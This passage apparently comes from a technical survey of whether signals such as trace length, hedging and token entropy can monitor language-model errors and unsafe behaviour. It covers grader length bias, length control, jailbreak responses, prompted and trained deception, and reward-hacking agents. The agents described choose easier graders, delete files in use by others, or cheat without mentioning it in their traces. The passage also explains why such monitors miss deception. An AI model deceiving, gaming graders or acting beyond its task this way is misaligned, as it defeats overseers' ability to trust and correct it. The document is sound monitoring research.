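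If the grader had made the same 100 mistakes evenly across both groups, length would have scored 0.5. A monitor that treats short answers as risky would score 0.38 with the biased grader, although it is no worse than the monitor that treats long answers as risky, which scores 0.62.

### Graders that penalise length

Many studies of model confidence have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the words in an answer with those in a reference. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, calculates the share of each that this sequence makes up, and combines the two shares into an F1 score. Evaluators mark an answer right if the score passes a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

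Suppose the reference is "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" scores 1. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so its score is

$$\frac{2 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 1}{\frac{1}{6} + 1} \approx 0.29.$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the grader marks this correct answer as wrong. According to Santilli and colleagues, Kuhn and colleagues used this grader in their original tests of semantic entropy.

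Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods of estimating uncertainty with seven graders, on four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters. Some graders count shared words, some compare embeddings, and some are language models that judge whether the answer matches the reference. Changing only the grader changed which methods ranked highest. Length did about as well as the other methods with most of the word-overlap and embedding graders, but ranked last with the language-model judges.

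To find out which graders were reliable, they collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed most closely with people, and their scores didn't depend on answer length. A version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer came second. Extra words don't lower that score, but a model can inflate it by listing several possible answers.

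Length bias affects the evaluation of translation as well as question answering. *Penalizing Length* (2025) defines it as the gap, at a given length, between a metric's average predicted score and the true quality. It found that automatic metrics underrated translations more as they got longer.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could also affect both a language-model judge and a monitor based on expressed confidence. For example, a judge biased toward assertive answers might mark correct ones that contain "maybe" as wrong, and a hedge monitor would then get credit for flagging them. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the monitor, because its errors could affect both.

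### What changed when researchers regraded the answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports how much the grading method affects the measured performance of detectors for hallucinations, or made-up facts. The researchers generated answers to three question-answering datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then calculated each detector's AUROC twice, once with labels from ROUGE-L and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini as judge.

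The table gives averages over the datasets. Perplexity is a rescaled average log-probability, and length-normalized entropy averages uncertainty over several samples. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal activations. The last column gives each score's correlation with answer length.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Correlation with length (Llama / Mistral) |
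|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.84 / −0.42 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.31 / −0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.44 / 0.63 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 | −0.19 / 0.31 |

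Eigenscore and eRank beat semantic entropy for Llama with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy was the best detector for both models with the judge's labels. The measured performance of Eigenscore and eRank, which are closely tied to length, dropped by 0.08 to 0.16, as we would expect if ROUGE-L had inflated it because they flag long answers. Length bias can't account for all of the changes, though, because perplexity's performance didn't drop for Llama, where perplexity rises steeply with length, and dropped more than any other detector's for Mistral, where perplexity decreases with length.

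The paper's headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is for perplexity with Mistral on one dataset, NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%. It is more useful to measure from chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. The margin above chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

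The evidence for trusting the judge comes from 200 Mistral answers that three people labelled. Agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L, where 1 is perfect. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably agree better with the human labels on a random sample. ROUGE-L's errors also depend on the prompt. When the prompt included example answers in the expected format, eRank's loss for Llama shrank from 0.127 to 0.029.

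The researchers also lengthened Mistral's answers without adding facts, by repeating their sentences. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, even though no detector had become better at finding errors.

Length did fairly well as a detector even with the judge's labels. With example answers in the prompt, the length of a single answer had a mean AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral. For Mistral, that was better than perplexity (0.635) and length-normalized entropy (0.659) and nearly matched Eigenscore (0.694) and eRank (0.697). For Llama, single-answer length was the weakest score in the comparison, and perplexity was the strongest at 0.784. The average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, but it needs as much generation as semantic entropy, which scored 0.773 and 0.732.

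This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues, who found that length ranked last when language models were the judges. The results possibly differ because Santilli's team asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves little room for length to vary, whereas the Mistral and Llama models in *The Illusion of Progress* often ignored instructions to be brief.

Most of the results on reasoning models in the earlier sections are less vulnerable to this problem because they come from multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems with a single answer. A grader that compares option letters or numbers ignores the length of the working. Grading errors can still be related to length when the grader can't find an answer. In Althoubi's multiple-choice tests, the grader couldn't match 7% of Gemma-3-12B's responses on GPQA-Diamond to an option, usually because the model gave a calculated value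 instead of a letter, and it counted them as wrong. These responses tended to be longer, which inflated the AUROC of length for the Gemma models on these tests.

### Removing the effect of length

Even when the grader is sound, a monitor's success can still come from length. There are two main ways to test for this by controlling for length.

Regression estimates how the monitor's score changes with length and subtracts the part that length predicts. Uncertainty-LINE, which Vashurin and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with a straight line. Suppose the line predicts two hedges plus four more per 1,000 tokens. A 3,000-token trace with 20 hedges gets a corrected score of +6, because the line predicts 14. An 8,000-token trace with 30 hedges has more hedges but gets −4, because the line predicts 34. Vashurin and colleagues found that curved fits did no better, but warned that a straight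 line may not suit multi-step reasoning, so Althoubi replaced the scores and lengths with their ranks before fitting.

Matching compares only outputs of similar length. *U-Space* applied it to three open-weight reasoning models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, on four benchmarks with 1,000 questions each. It divided each model's answers on each benchmark into ten equal groups by token count, calculated AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. It excluded answers that hit the token limit, so cut-offs can't explain the figures.

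| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Peak entropy | 0.677 | 0.627 |
| Average log-probability | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |

Before matching for length, all six scores look almost equally good. After matching, mean entropy and average log-probability lose less than 0.02 AUROC, so they mostly detect something other than length. TokUR, which runs the model five times with small random changes to its weights, has the highest AUROC before matching but falls below mean entropy afterwards. Peak entropy also loses more than mean entropy, as expected, because a longer trace has more chances to contain one very uncertain token.

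Length's AUROC doesn't fall quite to 0.5, because answers within a group still differ a little in length. Wider groups leave more variation. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems in which several language models work together, used four groups instead of ten, and length still had an AUROC of 0.560. Matching also fails when lengths hardly vary. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) couldn't use matching on one dataset of long answers, where 99.45% of the responses from Llama 2 13B stopped at the 256-token limit.

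A more direct test is to predict correctness from length alone, then add the monitor's score and measure the improvement. *UMAS* starts with both length and the total log-probability of the output. Adding its score raised the AUROC by about 0.04 on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 14 of 20 settings.

These methods of controlling for length don't show that length is a bad signal. A monitor that loses its advantage under length control may still catch errors, but the operator could have caught most of them by counting tokens. Answers of similar length can also come from questions of different difficulty, so a score that still predicts errors among them may be picking out hard questions rather than bad attempts.

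### Adding length without adding information

Length control works on traces that the model wrote naturally, in which length, difficulty and content vary together. *U-Space* therefore also changed length directly. It gave Gemma 4 a set of 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded the model's answers with an empty reasoning trace. It then filled the trace before each answer with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), in steps up to 20,000 tokens, and checked at each length that the same answer was still the model's most likely continuation. The answer and its correctness stayed fixed, so any change in a score came from the filler.

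Scores that add up uncertainty over all tokens, including TokUR, kept rising as the filler grew. Scores that average over tokens, including mean entropy and average log-probability, moved towards their values for the very predictable filler. The invented answer "in May 1912" from the previous section shows why. Its three tokens have a total entropy of 1.54 and a mean of 0.51. With 997 filler tokens at an entropy of 0.01 each, the total rises to 11.5 and the mean falls to 0.012, so the same answer looks much riskier by the sum and much safer by the average.

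The probability of the first generated token stayed almost constant, since later tokens can't affect it. But it predicted errors poorly in the main tests, with an AUROC of 0.533, so being insensitive to length is not enough to make a score useful.

The experiment shows that length can still affect an average when the added text is unusually predictable, even though researchers often call averages "length-normalized". Counting to 20,000 is an extreme case, and the small loss for mean entropy in the matching test suggests that the effect is modest in ordinary traces. It could be larger in traces with a lot of boilerplate or copied text. An operator comparing mean entropy across such outputs could calculate it over the answer alone, or over the part of the trace that isn't copied.

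### Do hedges add anything to length?

The best-known evidence against hedges is Althoubi's result for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where controlling for length reduced the AUROC of the hedge count from 0.807 to 0.474. The gap between 0.474 and chance (0.5) is probably noise, because the model got only about 170 of 4,000 answers wrong and most of these came from about 25 problems. The drop from 0.807 is far too large to dismiss as noise.

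In Althoubi, dividing the number of hedges by length, rather than removing length by regression, gave an AUROC of 0.611, well below that of the raw count but still above chance. This doesn't fully control for length, however, because hedge density may itself rise with length.

The other figure is for Gemma-3-12B, where the hedge count's AUROC fell from 0.467 to 0.148 after length control. This more likely comes from a problem with the regression method than from answers with more hedges being right much more often than others of the same length. Most of this model's answers probably contain no hedges, and among those answers the corrected score depends only on length, with longer answers scoring as safer. If the regression line predicts one hedge per 500 tokens, for example, hedge-free answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens get corrected scores of −1 and −4. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this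 model, and reversing it gives 0.107, close to the reported 0.148. This is less of a concern for Qwen3-8B, whose traces on these problems averaged more than 5,000 tokens and probably almost all contained hedges.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared how people and six open-weight reasoning models spend effort on the same problems. Wang measured hedges per 1,000 characters and controlled for trace length, the problem and the model. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69). On Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems, the estimated difference was larger (0.82), but the interval ran from −0.82 to 2.45. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

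The H-ARC result doesn't show that hedges would make a useful monitor. A difference in averages can be statistically significant even when the two groups overlap almost completely, and Wang didn't calculate an AUROC for hedging. Each model answered each puzzle only once, so the analysis compares models that failed a puzzle with models that solved it, rather than successful and failed attempts by the same model. The list of hedges also includes "wait", "actually" and "let me reconsider", which may indicate a change of plan more than doubt.

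A third test, in *U-Space*, used a different vocabulary. The researchers counted how many of the 61 uncertainty terms in a published list, such as "unclear" and "doubtful", appeared in each trace.

| Model | Doubt words, all traces | Doubt words, similar lengths | Length, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.559 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.604 | 0.544 | 0.527 |
| Magistral | 0.634 | 0.586 | 0.523 |

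For Gemma 4, the small differences in length within each group account for any signal that remains. For Qwen3.5, a little signal may remain beyond those differences, and for Magistral some clearly does.

These results are compatible. A plain hedge count mostly detects length, and its remaining signal is small and depends on the model and the task. A better-designed measure may add more information beyond length. The hedge-to-verify ratio in *SELFDOUBT* clearly beat length on full traces, which would be hard to explain if the ratio were only a noisy measure of length. Nobody has yet tested the ratio while controlling for length, though this would take little work because it needs no new model outputs.

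### Minimum checks for a credible test

A test of any surface feature should include a length-only baseline, evaluated on the same answers and labels. If the monitor was trained on labelled examples, the baseline should be trained on them too, because length sometimes predicts errors in ways that a simple "longer is worse" rule misses. If the monitor only slightly outperforms the baseline, the evaluator should also check whether length and the monitor's score together predict errors better than length alone on held-out answers.

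The grader must also be insensitive to length. Exact matching of numbers or option letters comes closest, if the evaluator separately reports how many responses were cut off or had no answer to grade. For free-form answers, Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language-model judge after checking it against human labels on the same task. That check should look at short and long answers separately, since high overall agreement can hide a bias. In the example with 1,000 answers, the biased grader is right 90% of the time, but a person who checked 50 correct short answers and 50 correct long ones would find that it had marked none of the short answers and about 12 of the long ones wrong.

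## Can the same signals detect unsafe behaviour?

Length, hedging and entropy are less reliable at detecting unsafe behaviour than at detecting errors. Entropy separates refusals from harmful answers fairly well in small models, but perhaps only because refusals use stock phrases. When a model deceives, its token entropy may rise or fall, depending on the model. In agents that cheat, entropy gives a weak signal at best, and no published work appears to have tested trace length or hedge counts on these agents.

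One reason is that the signals in the earlier sections track uncertainty. A model that gets an answer wrong is often unsure of it, but a model that deceives may know the right answer. Suppose a model knows that a painter was born in May, but its instructions are to say June. It may give "June" a probability of 0.98. The entropy is then as low as for an honest answer, because token probabilities measure how predictable the next word is given the whole prompt, including the instruction to lie. Similarly, an agent can delete someone else's files without any doubt about which command to type.

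Uncertainty and unsafe behaviour can still occur together. A model may cheat because it can't solve the task, for example, or its safety training may conflict with a harmful request.

### Refusals and harmful answers

The best evidence for entropy comes from *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). *Safety Instincts* tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, prompts written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse, and compared the mean token entropy of safe and harmful responses.

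| Model | Safe | Harmful | Cohen's d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. The last column is a rough conversion that assumes bell curves of equal width, although the harmful responses were more spread out. At each model's best threshold, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 57 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

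Safe refusals had low entropy from the first tokens, while harmful responses had higher and more variable entropy throughout. Words that name the harm had the lowest entropy on average, and words that signal willingness to help had the highest.

### Danger or stock phrasing?

Shen and colleagues' explanation for this gap suggests that entropy detects stock phrasing. Safety training repeatedly trains a model to refuse, so its refusals come from a small set of templates. Once it has written "I cannot provide", the next few words are easy to predict. Harmful answers have no such template, and neither do harmless answers to ordinary questions. The comparison above includes only responses to jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show whether these harmless answers have entropy as high as harmful ones. If they do, an entropy alarm will flag much of a model's everyday traffic.

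There is some sign that the same signals can detect unsafe behaviour. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) measured a mean entropy of 1.11 for Qwen3-32B's answers to 100 ethical dilemmas without instructions to lie, and its automatic judge flagged almost none as deceptive. The harmful answers from the two Qwen2.5 models averaged 1.02 and 1.41. This comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ. A proper test would compare harmful answers with harmless ones from the same model, on similar topics and of similar length.

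If entropy only helps detect refusals, it adds little to a monitor with access to the text, because a simple search for phrases like "I cannot help" would find most of them. Refusals also tend to be short, so length alone might work nearly as well. The operator's harder problem is to find the dangerous answers among those that aren't refusals.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) found a related pattern in three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions safely, and that safe version after further training on insecure code. Such further training is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Giordani gave all three the opening "I wish I could" and looked at the 15 most likely next words. The safely trained version had low entropy and favoured words like "help" and "provide". The other two had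 higher entropy, and their candidates included "control" and "erase".

This result fits the idea that safety training concentrates probability on a few familiar phrases and that later training can undo this. But the result compares different models at one position in a sentence, so it doesn't show that a single model's harmful answers have higher entropy than its harmless ones. The base model also had high entropy, although it had no harmful training, so an operator could at most take a rise in entropy as a sign that a model has lost some of its safety training.

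### Entropy as a reward

Shen and colleagues also used entropy to train models. They rewarded responses for low mean entropy, using a version of GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier. The method needed 15,000 prompts but no labels showing which responses were safe.

Before this training, the four models resisted between 82.8% and 95.6% of the jailbreak attacks in a standard test. Afterwards they resisted between 98.7% and 100%. Rewarding high entropy instead of low entropy lowered Llama 3.1 8B's resistance from 84.3% to 72.1%, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. Rewarding low perplexity, which is closely related to high log-probability, worked nearly as well as rewarding low entropy.

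These results show that low entropy correlates with refusal, but they are weaker evidence that entropy would work as a runtime monitor. The training compares several responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a threshold that works across prompts. A monitor usually scores a single response and has to compare it with responses to quite different requests.

The side effects also fit the stock-phrasing explanation. As training went on, the model sometimes refused harmless questions. The reward is higher for predictable text, and a refusal is predictable even when the request is harmless. When the researchers let Llama 3.1 8B drift further from its original behaviour, it resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a general reasoning benchmark. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), training with token entropy as the reward collapsed, even with a penalty for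 moving away from the original model. Entropy may work better for safety because the most predictable response to a harmful request is often the right one, which isn't true of a hard programming problem.

### What happens to token probabilities when a model deceives

Asad and colleagues tested deception directly in three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. They used five system prompts:

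- **Neutral** asks for an answer.
- **Persuasive** asks for the correct answer, argued as persuasively as possible.
- **Plain falsehood** asks for a wrong answer, stated plainly.
- **Credible falsehood** asks for a wrong answer that appears honest.
- **Inflated falsehood** also asks the model to report the highest confidence it can justify.

The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas. DeceptionBench has 300 scenarios with pressure to mislead, such as selling counterfeit goods. MASK supplied 334 items that test whether a model contradicts known facts or spreads disinformation. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read each question, trace and answer and judged whether the response was deceptive. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators (an F1 of 0.916 for deceptive responses).

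On ThoughtCrime, the models almost never deceived under the first two prompts and usually did under the other three. The table shows how mean entropy and length changed. Length here covers the whole response, including the reasoning.

| Model | Change in entropy under the three falsehood prompts | Tokens, neutral | Tokens, falsehood prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −0.135 to −0.055 | 451 | 473 to 522 |
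| gpt-oss-20b | +0.155 to +0.226 | 485 | 665 to 817 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +0.042 to +0.083 | 1,673 | 2,186 to 2,525 |

Entropy fell in Qwen and rose in the other two models. A threshold that flags high entropy would therefore flag the wrong responses in Qwen. On the other two benchmarks, the credible and inflated falsehood prompts again raised entropy in gpt-oss, by 0.09 to 0.14, but changed it by about 0.05 or less in the other models. Asad and colleagues conclude that no common direction marks deception.

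Length was more consistent, as nearly every falsehood prompt made the average response longer on all three benchmarks. This could be because inventing a plausible wrong answer takes more work than giving the right one. But these are averages for each prompt, so the extra length may come from the instruction rather than from deception. A monitor also can't compare a response with the one the model would have written under a neutral prompt.

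The neutral and persuasive prompts give a fairer test because they never ask for a falsehood. On DeceptionBench and MASK, the models sometimes deceived anyway. The next table shows how well two signals ranked these deceptive responses above the others. The signals are the average probability of the tokens the model produced and its verbalized confidence that the answer is factually correct.

| Model and benchmark | Token probability (AUROC) | Verbalized confidence (AUROC) |
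|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| gpt-oss-20b, DeceptionBench | 0.754 | 0.600 |

Token probability was close to chance in one case and moderately useful in two. The gpt-oss result is based on only 33 deceptive responses. When the researchers pooled all five prompts, the AUROC of token probability on DeceptionBench was 0.856 for gpt-oss but 0.401 for GLM, so GLM's deceptive responses were slightly more predictable than its honest ones.

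Verbalized confidence did much better for Qwen and GLM. These models would make a misleading claim and then, in a separate field of the same response, rate it as unlikely to be true. The question has to be about truth, because the AUROC fell to between 0.558 and 0.732 for these two models when Asad and colleagues instead asked how firmly the model could defend its answer. The ratings also stayed low when the model received only the question and its answer in a new conversation, so an operator could ask for the rating afterwards with one more short call.

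### When training produces the falsehood

Training can make a model give false answers without any instruction or pressure in the prompt. Asad and colleagues tested published models that answer yes-or-no questions correctly but give the opposite answer when the prompt contains an irrelevant detail, such as a morning timestamp. Six combinations of model and detail worked well enough to study.

In five of the six models, token probability separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.98, often better than verbalized confidence did. In the sixth, a version of Qwen2.5-72B, neither signal did better than chance. The high scores should be treated with caution. All the false answers came from prompts with the added detail and all the correct ones from prompts without it, so token probability may partly have detected the unusual prompt.

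It is also unclear whether these models were lying. The sixth model assigned its false answers an average probability of 0.87 of being true. If training has changed what a model treats as true, its false answers are closer to confident errors than to deception.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to remove this ambiguity by training 13 models to hide something and checking in the reasoning traces that the models still held the belief they denied. One model, for example, assumed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings to match, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The detector they tested asks the model several unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and feeds the log-probabilities of the model's answers to a classifier.

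This detector worked on models that had been told to lie, and across 31 open-weight models it worked better on the more capable ones. On the models trained to lie, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was close to 0.5, which is chance. Probes for deception also lost much of their accuracy. A judge that read the reasoning traces did best, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose traces revealed their beliefs. So a log-probability monitor's success on prompted lies is poor evidence that it will catch lies a model has learned to tell.

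### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. The most direct test of whether entropy can detect it is Wilhelm and Kao's *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026). They trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Falcon models on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. The models then acted as agents in a text-based household simulation with added actions, such as choosing an easier grader or claiming the task was complete. At each step, a classifier used the entropy of the agent's reasoning to predict whether its next action would be bad.

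For Qwen, the classifier that used entropy predicted bad actions with an AUROC of 0.601, compared with 0.565 for one that read the model's activations. Bad actions included invalid moves, counterproductive moves and cheating, and 53% of all steps led to one. For explicit cheating, which followed 2.5% of steps, the activation classifier reached 0.769. Adding entropy lowered this to 0.744, although it improved another measure that gives more weight to the steps ranked as riskiest. Entropy was therefore more useful when the target included ordinary mistakes, as the difference between error and deception would suggest.

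In all three model families, versions trained on reward hacking had lower mean entropy than versions trained only on ordinary examples. For Qwen, the means were 0.465 and 0.589. A monitor that treats low entropy as safe would therefore rate the models trained to cheat as safer. Giordani, by contrast, found that entropy rose after training on insecure code. Mean entropy also did not track how much a model cheated. Two Qwen versions both averaged 0.465, but one chose the easier grader in 22.5% of steps and the other in 1.0%.

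*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the method closest to a length test, detecting reward hacking in mathematics and coding tasks by measuring how much reasoning effort the model needs. Exploiting a loophole may take less effort than solving the problem. If so, short traces would be a sign of reward hacking, whereas long traces are the warning sign for errors. However, the method is more elaborate than a token count, so its success doesn't show that a plain length threshold would work. Other recent detectors, such as the one in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), use the model's activations.

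A more basic problem with wording cues is that the trace may not mention the cheating at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, such as searching the internet for a solution when the rules forbade it. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models often did not reason about the cheating action in their traces. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for that action, so a monitor would usually have no hedges to count there. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

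These results don't show whether hedges elsewhere in a run would help. In one of AISI's cases, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat. Long traces and expressions of doubt might warn of that kind of cheating, because the model fails at the task before it cheats. They would be less likely to reveal an agent that takes a shortcut straight away.

### How often does the model cheat?

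Even a much better monitor could be useful for one model and nearly useless for another, because its precision depends on the base rate of unsafe behaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which the agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Across 20 models, the cheating rate ranges from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

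The table applies the example monitor from the first section, which catches 60% of bad outputs and flags 5% of good ones, to four of these models. The 4.1% figure comes from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating | Precision | Cheating among unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 9% | 0.3% |
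| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 51% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 95% | 42% |

In 10,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, the monitor would raise 48 true alarms and 496 false ones. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, nearly every alarm would be true, but the monitor would miss 2,512 cheating runs, and 42% of the runs it didn't flag would involve cheating. An operator of that model would do better to check every run or change models. The monitor is most useful for models between these extremes, where checking every run is wasteful but a good share of alarms are real.

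The assumed error rates are also optimistic. If scores for good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor needs an AUROC of about 0.91 to catch 60% of bad runs at a 5% false-positive rate. Wilhelm and Kao measured an AUROC of roughly 0.60 for entropy on bad actions, which would catch only about 10% at the same false-positive rate. Fewer than 2% of the alarms for GPT-6.2 Astra would then be true.

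Operators also can't take the base rate from a public test, since it depends on the task and the prompt. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's cybersecurity tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that stricter instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. If the error rates of the monitor in the table stayed the same, that reduction alone would lower its precision from 86% to 53%, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

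## Do the signals hold up on new tasks and models?

Length and agreement usually still rank answers better than chance on a new task, though less well than on the task where they were first measured. Token entropy and log-probability are less predictable, and their relationship to correctness can even reverse. Thresholds transfer worst, and any statistical guarantees attached to them depend on future traffic resembling the data used to set them.

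Four kinds of distribution shift matter to an operator:

- **Harder questions** on the same subject and in the same format.
- **A new subject or answer format**, such as a move from open-ended mathematics to multiple-choice science.
- **A new model**, which includes the same model with reasoning switched on. (The next section covers further training.)
- **A new harness**, the software that gives a model its tools, passes back the results and decides when a run ends.

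Any of these shifts can weaken the ranking, or leave it intact but make the threshold wrong (see the first section). An operator can reset the threshold with new labelled answers, but they can't restore a ranking that the signal no longer provides.

### How much do signals lose on other benchmarks?

Althoubi tested the first three shifts on eight models: Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning on and off, two Olmo-3 reasoning models, and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, giving 74,944 samples in total. MATH-500 was the home benchmark, where Althoubi fitted every signal that needed fitting. The other four were the open-ended mathematics competitions AIME and AMC and the multiple-choice sets GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

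The table shows how much AUROC each signal lost between MATH-500 and the other four benchmarks pooled together. A negative number is a gain.

| Model | Length | Agreement | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.129 | 0.122 | −0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.111 | 0.113 | −0.146 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.161 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.079 | −0.007 | −0.027 |
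| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.127 | 0.094 | −0.010 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.180 | 0.132 | −0.076 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.220 | 0.167 | −0.101 |
| **Mean** | **0.140** | **0.104** | **−0.061** |

Length got worse in all eight models, and Althoubi calls it the least portable of the signals. But agreement lost nearly as much on average, so most of the loss is not specific to length. One shared cause is lucky guessing on multiple-choice questions, which limits every signal taken from the output. For the two Gemma models, length's true loss is probably larger than the table shows, because the grading problem described earlier inflated its AUROC on the multiple-choice sets.

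Log-probability improved in six of the eight models, but that doesn't make it a better signal. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.5 everywhere would show no drop, and a signal that starts out weak has more room to improve.

### Harder questions

AIME and AMC have the same subject and format as MATH-500 but harder problems. Length did not consistently perform worse on them. Its AUROC ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500 and was sometimes above and sometimes below that range on the harder sets. Most of the loss in the table therefore probably comes from the multiple-choice sets.

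A length threshold is a different matter. These are Althoubi's figures for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, where the lengths come from the first of the eight answers to each problem:

| Benchmark | Mean output tokens | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5,251 | 4.3% |
| AMC | 10,376 | 10.4% |
| AIME | 16,058 | 27.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9,458 | 37.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4,896 | 16.7% |

Answers on AIME are on average three times as long as on MATH-500, yet 72% of them are correct. A cut-off of 12,000 tokens chosen on MATH-500, the easier benchmark, would therefore flag a large share of the correct AIME answers. Within each benchmark, length still helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

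Token entropy was less stable than length. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, the mean entropy of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, the harder set. High entropy was therefore a mild sign of a correct answer on MATH-500 but a good sign of a wrong one on AIME. Some of this difference may be noise, since the model got only about 150 of its 4,000 MATH-500 answers wrong. About a third of the wrong AIME responses had no answer the grader could extract, so the entropy result there may partly reflect unfinished responses.

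The same measure was below chance on MATH-500 for all four Olmo-3 and Gemma-3 models and above chance for all four Qwen3 versions. Its average over the five benchmarks ranged from 0.453 to 0.621. Entropy over the eight sampled answers requires eight times as much generation but was much steadier. Its average was between 0.828 and 0.879 for every model, and it never fell below 0.599 on any benchmark.

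### A new subject or answer format

In the mathematics rows of the Qwen3-8B table, longer average answers go with more errors. This pattern does not hold across subjects. MMLU-Pro answers are slightly shorter than MATH-500 answers but are wrong four times as often, so a monitor with one length threshold for both would rate MMLU-Pro traffic as safer.

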